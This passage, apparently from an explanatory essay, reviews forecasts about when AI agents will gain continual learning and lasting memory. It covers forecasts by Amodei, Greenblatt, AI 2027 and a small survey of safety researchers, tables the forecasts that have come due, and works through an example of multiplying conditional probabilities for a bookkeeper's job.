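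But insiders have been wrong too. Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code at some point between June and September 2025, and as Greenblatt understands it, this didn't happen. Insiders also read their evidence differently from outside reviewers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

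None of METR's headline conclusions is about memory, so Amodei's evidence on continual learning still has no outside check. His remark has some value because he can see experiments that others can't, but it would be more useful if it included a date.

Personal experience is easier to examine but goes out of date quickly. Patel raised his rating of models within months, and Ball changed his mind after trying two new agents. Karpathy's estimate of a decade is a judgement based on long experience, and he has also said the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning.

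Those two statements are compatible. Patel notes that the training method behind reasoning models looks simple in hindsight, yet OpenAI took about two years to get from GPT-4 to its first reasoning model. If continual learning needs five ideas that each take two years, it would take a decade if each idea depends on the one before, but could take two years if researchers can work on all five at once.

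*AI 2027* is a scenario, so it has to give every event a date, however unsure its writers are. The dates let people check its predictions as time passes. It predicted that the leading models of early 2026 would be bad at long tasks in general but able to do programming assignments of several hours, which was about right. Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings put Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's overall pace. It next predicts that by early 2027 the leading company's model will be learning almost continuously, with new weights every day. Outsiders may not be able to check this, because in the scenario it happens inside the company.

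Patel and Kokotajlo gave a separate date for learning on the job, but Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" covers a set of abilities without a separate estimate for memory. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the forecast depends on solving the memory problem.

### What counts as solved

Douglas didn't define a "satisfying" solution. Depending on the definition, companies already have one or may not have one for decades.

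| What "solved" could mean | Whose forecast it suits | State of the evidence in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and skills make later work better | Mowshowitz | True for some tasks and models, by very different amounts |
| A company updates the weights every day with records of real work | *AI 2027* | Not part of the documented memory features in Claude Code or ChatGPT |
| Agents in wide use learn efficiently and forget little | The 2026 survey of safety researchers | Partial results, mostly in small models |
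| An agent improves over six months as a good employee does | Patel, Kokotajlo | Tests are too short to show it |
| A system finds its own problems and training data, and learns without overwriting | Bing Liu | Liu said in January 2026 that this was still undemonstrated |

Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, wrote a textbook on continual learning. He told Transformer that *Nested Learning*, which many people online took for a breakthrough, was probably just making the model "forget a little bit less". When an investor asked Behrouz, its lead author, how far the work went towards continual learning, Behrouz said it might be enough but he doubted it. Academic researchers often also have robots in mind, which must handle far more kinds of input than an agent that works with text.

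The survey shows how much the wording matters. In 2026, ten AI safety researchers answered questions for a series of essays on continual learning, and one of them asked that their answers not be presented. Seven gave a probability that continual learners would be in wide use within three years. Five of the seven put it below 50 per cent, including three who put it below 30 per cent.

One respondent who answered 40 per cent would have said about 65 per cent if the question had asked for working prototypes held back by problems such as cost or security. Two others thought the definition seemed to require changes to the model's weights, which would exclude an agent that writes skills for itself.

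The survey also asked how likely it was that the first transformative AI systems would be continual learners. It defined transformative systems as those able to do the tasks in most full-time jobs, or tasks that earn more than half the world's wages. Four of six respondents put the probability above 50 per cent. They could still doubt that continual learning was close if they thought transformative AI was some way off too.

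Answers to each of the three forecasting questions spanned 70 percentage points. Each question received six or seven answers, so one more could noticeably change the majority or the median. The writers called the survey low-effort, and the respondents had been reading the writers' arguments, so the results are best taken as evidence that informed people disagree.

### Forecasts that have come due

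By December 2026 several of these forecasts had reached their dates or were within weeks of them.

| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | September 2025 | Missed, in Greenblatt's judgement |
| 50% horizon of 16 hours (trend, as Greenblatt read it) | End of 2026 | Reached by May |
| Research goes 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast (Greenblatt) | 2026 | Probably too low |
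| An agent does a person's taxes on request (Douglas and Bricken) | End of 2026 | Probably missed |
| Continual learning solved satisfactorily (Douglas) | 2026 | Depends on the definition |
| Clear that skills and context are enough (Mowshowitz) | 2026 | Right about the method so far, but not clear |

Douglas and Bricken's tax forecast described an agent that would go through a person's email and orders, chase missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and file the form. The nearest evidence is that in August Cotra couldn't find a clear case of an agent organising a birthday party, which involves much the same chasing and waiting. An agent might still do somebody's taxes by the end of the year, but the forecast was for agents that could do it reliably.

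Mowshowitz was right that products would rely on skills and context. In tests by Asawa and colleagues, the best system with fixed weights gained about a quarter of the improvement available from experience, which is useful but hardly "plenty good enough" for every job. Mowshowitz also expected the matter to be clear within the year, but Patel was still disputing it in August.

Douglas's forecast failed by Patel's definition but came true by the loosest one, since agents do use stored experience to improve at some kinds of work. Anthropic may also have succeeded internally without publishing the result.

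Anthropic's own forecast isn't due yet. Greenblatt gave it about a 6 per cent chance and set the start of July 2027 as the date when everyone could agree it had failed. To find earlier signs, he compressed the *AI 2027* timeline to 60 per cent of its length. On that timeline, agents should have been completing most engineering tasks that take a person many months by September 2026. In October, OpenAI's agents finished only 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. OpenAI is a different company, but Anthropic's staff were also telling METR that AI mainly assisted them.

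People underestimated how fast agents would improve on tasks with clear answers and overestimated how soon agents could run errands that depend on other people. A forecast of when agents will be able to learn a job may have to account for both kinds of progress.

### Multiplying the chances

A forecast that memory will arrive is easy to mistake for a forecast that jobs will go. Take an invented example, for the bookkeeper's job by some fixed date. Let M mean that agents have good lasting memory, C that they can carry work across days without a person restoring its state, and R that they take over the whole role. Then

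P(M, C and R) = P(M) × P(C given M) × P(R given M and C)

With chances of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, this comes to

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18

Each step has at least a 50 per cent chance of happening, but the chance of all three happening is only 18 per cent. Even if the memory step were certain, that combined chance would be 30 per cent.

The second and third numbers must be the probabilities of those steps given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose agents without good memory have only a 0.1 chance of task continuity. The overall chance of continuity is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4. Multiplying 0.6 by that 0.4 would give 0.24 for memory and continuity together, but the right answer is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

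The definition of memory can change the three probabilities without changing their product. Someone who counts good notes as memory might give 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, while someone who requires learning like a person's might give 0.25, 0.9 and 0.8. Both products are 0.18, so the two would give the bookkeeper the same odds even if they disagreed about whether memory is nearly solved.

The stricter forecaster would have to add the chance that agents take the job without humanlike learning. If that chance is 10 per cent in the remaining 75 per cent of cases, the total rises to about 26 per cent. Patel would put this extra chance close to zero, and Mowshowitz would put it much higher.

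All three numbers should also use the same deadline. Narayanan could accept high chances of memory and continuity by 2030 but still give the last step a low chance, because he expects firms to take decades to reorganise. He might give that step a very different chance for 2050.
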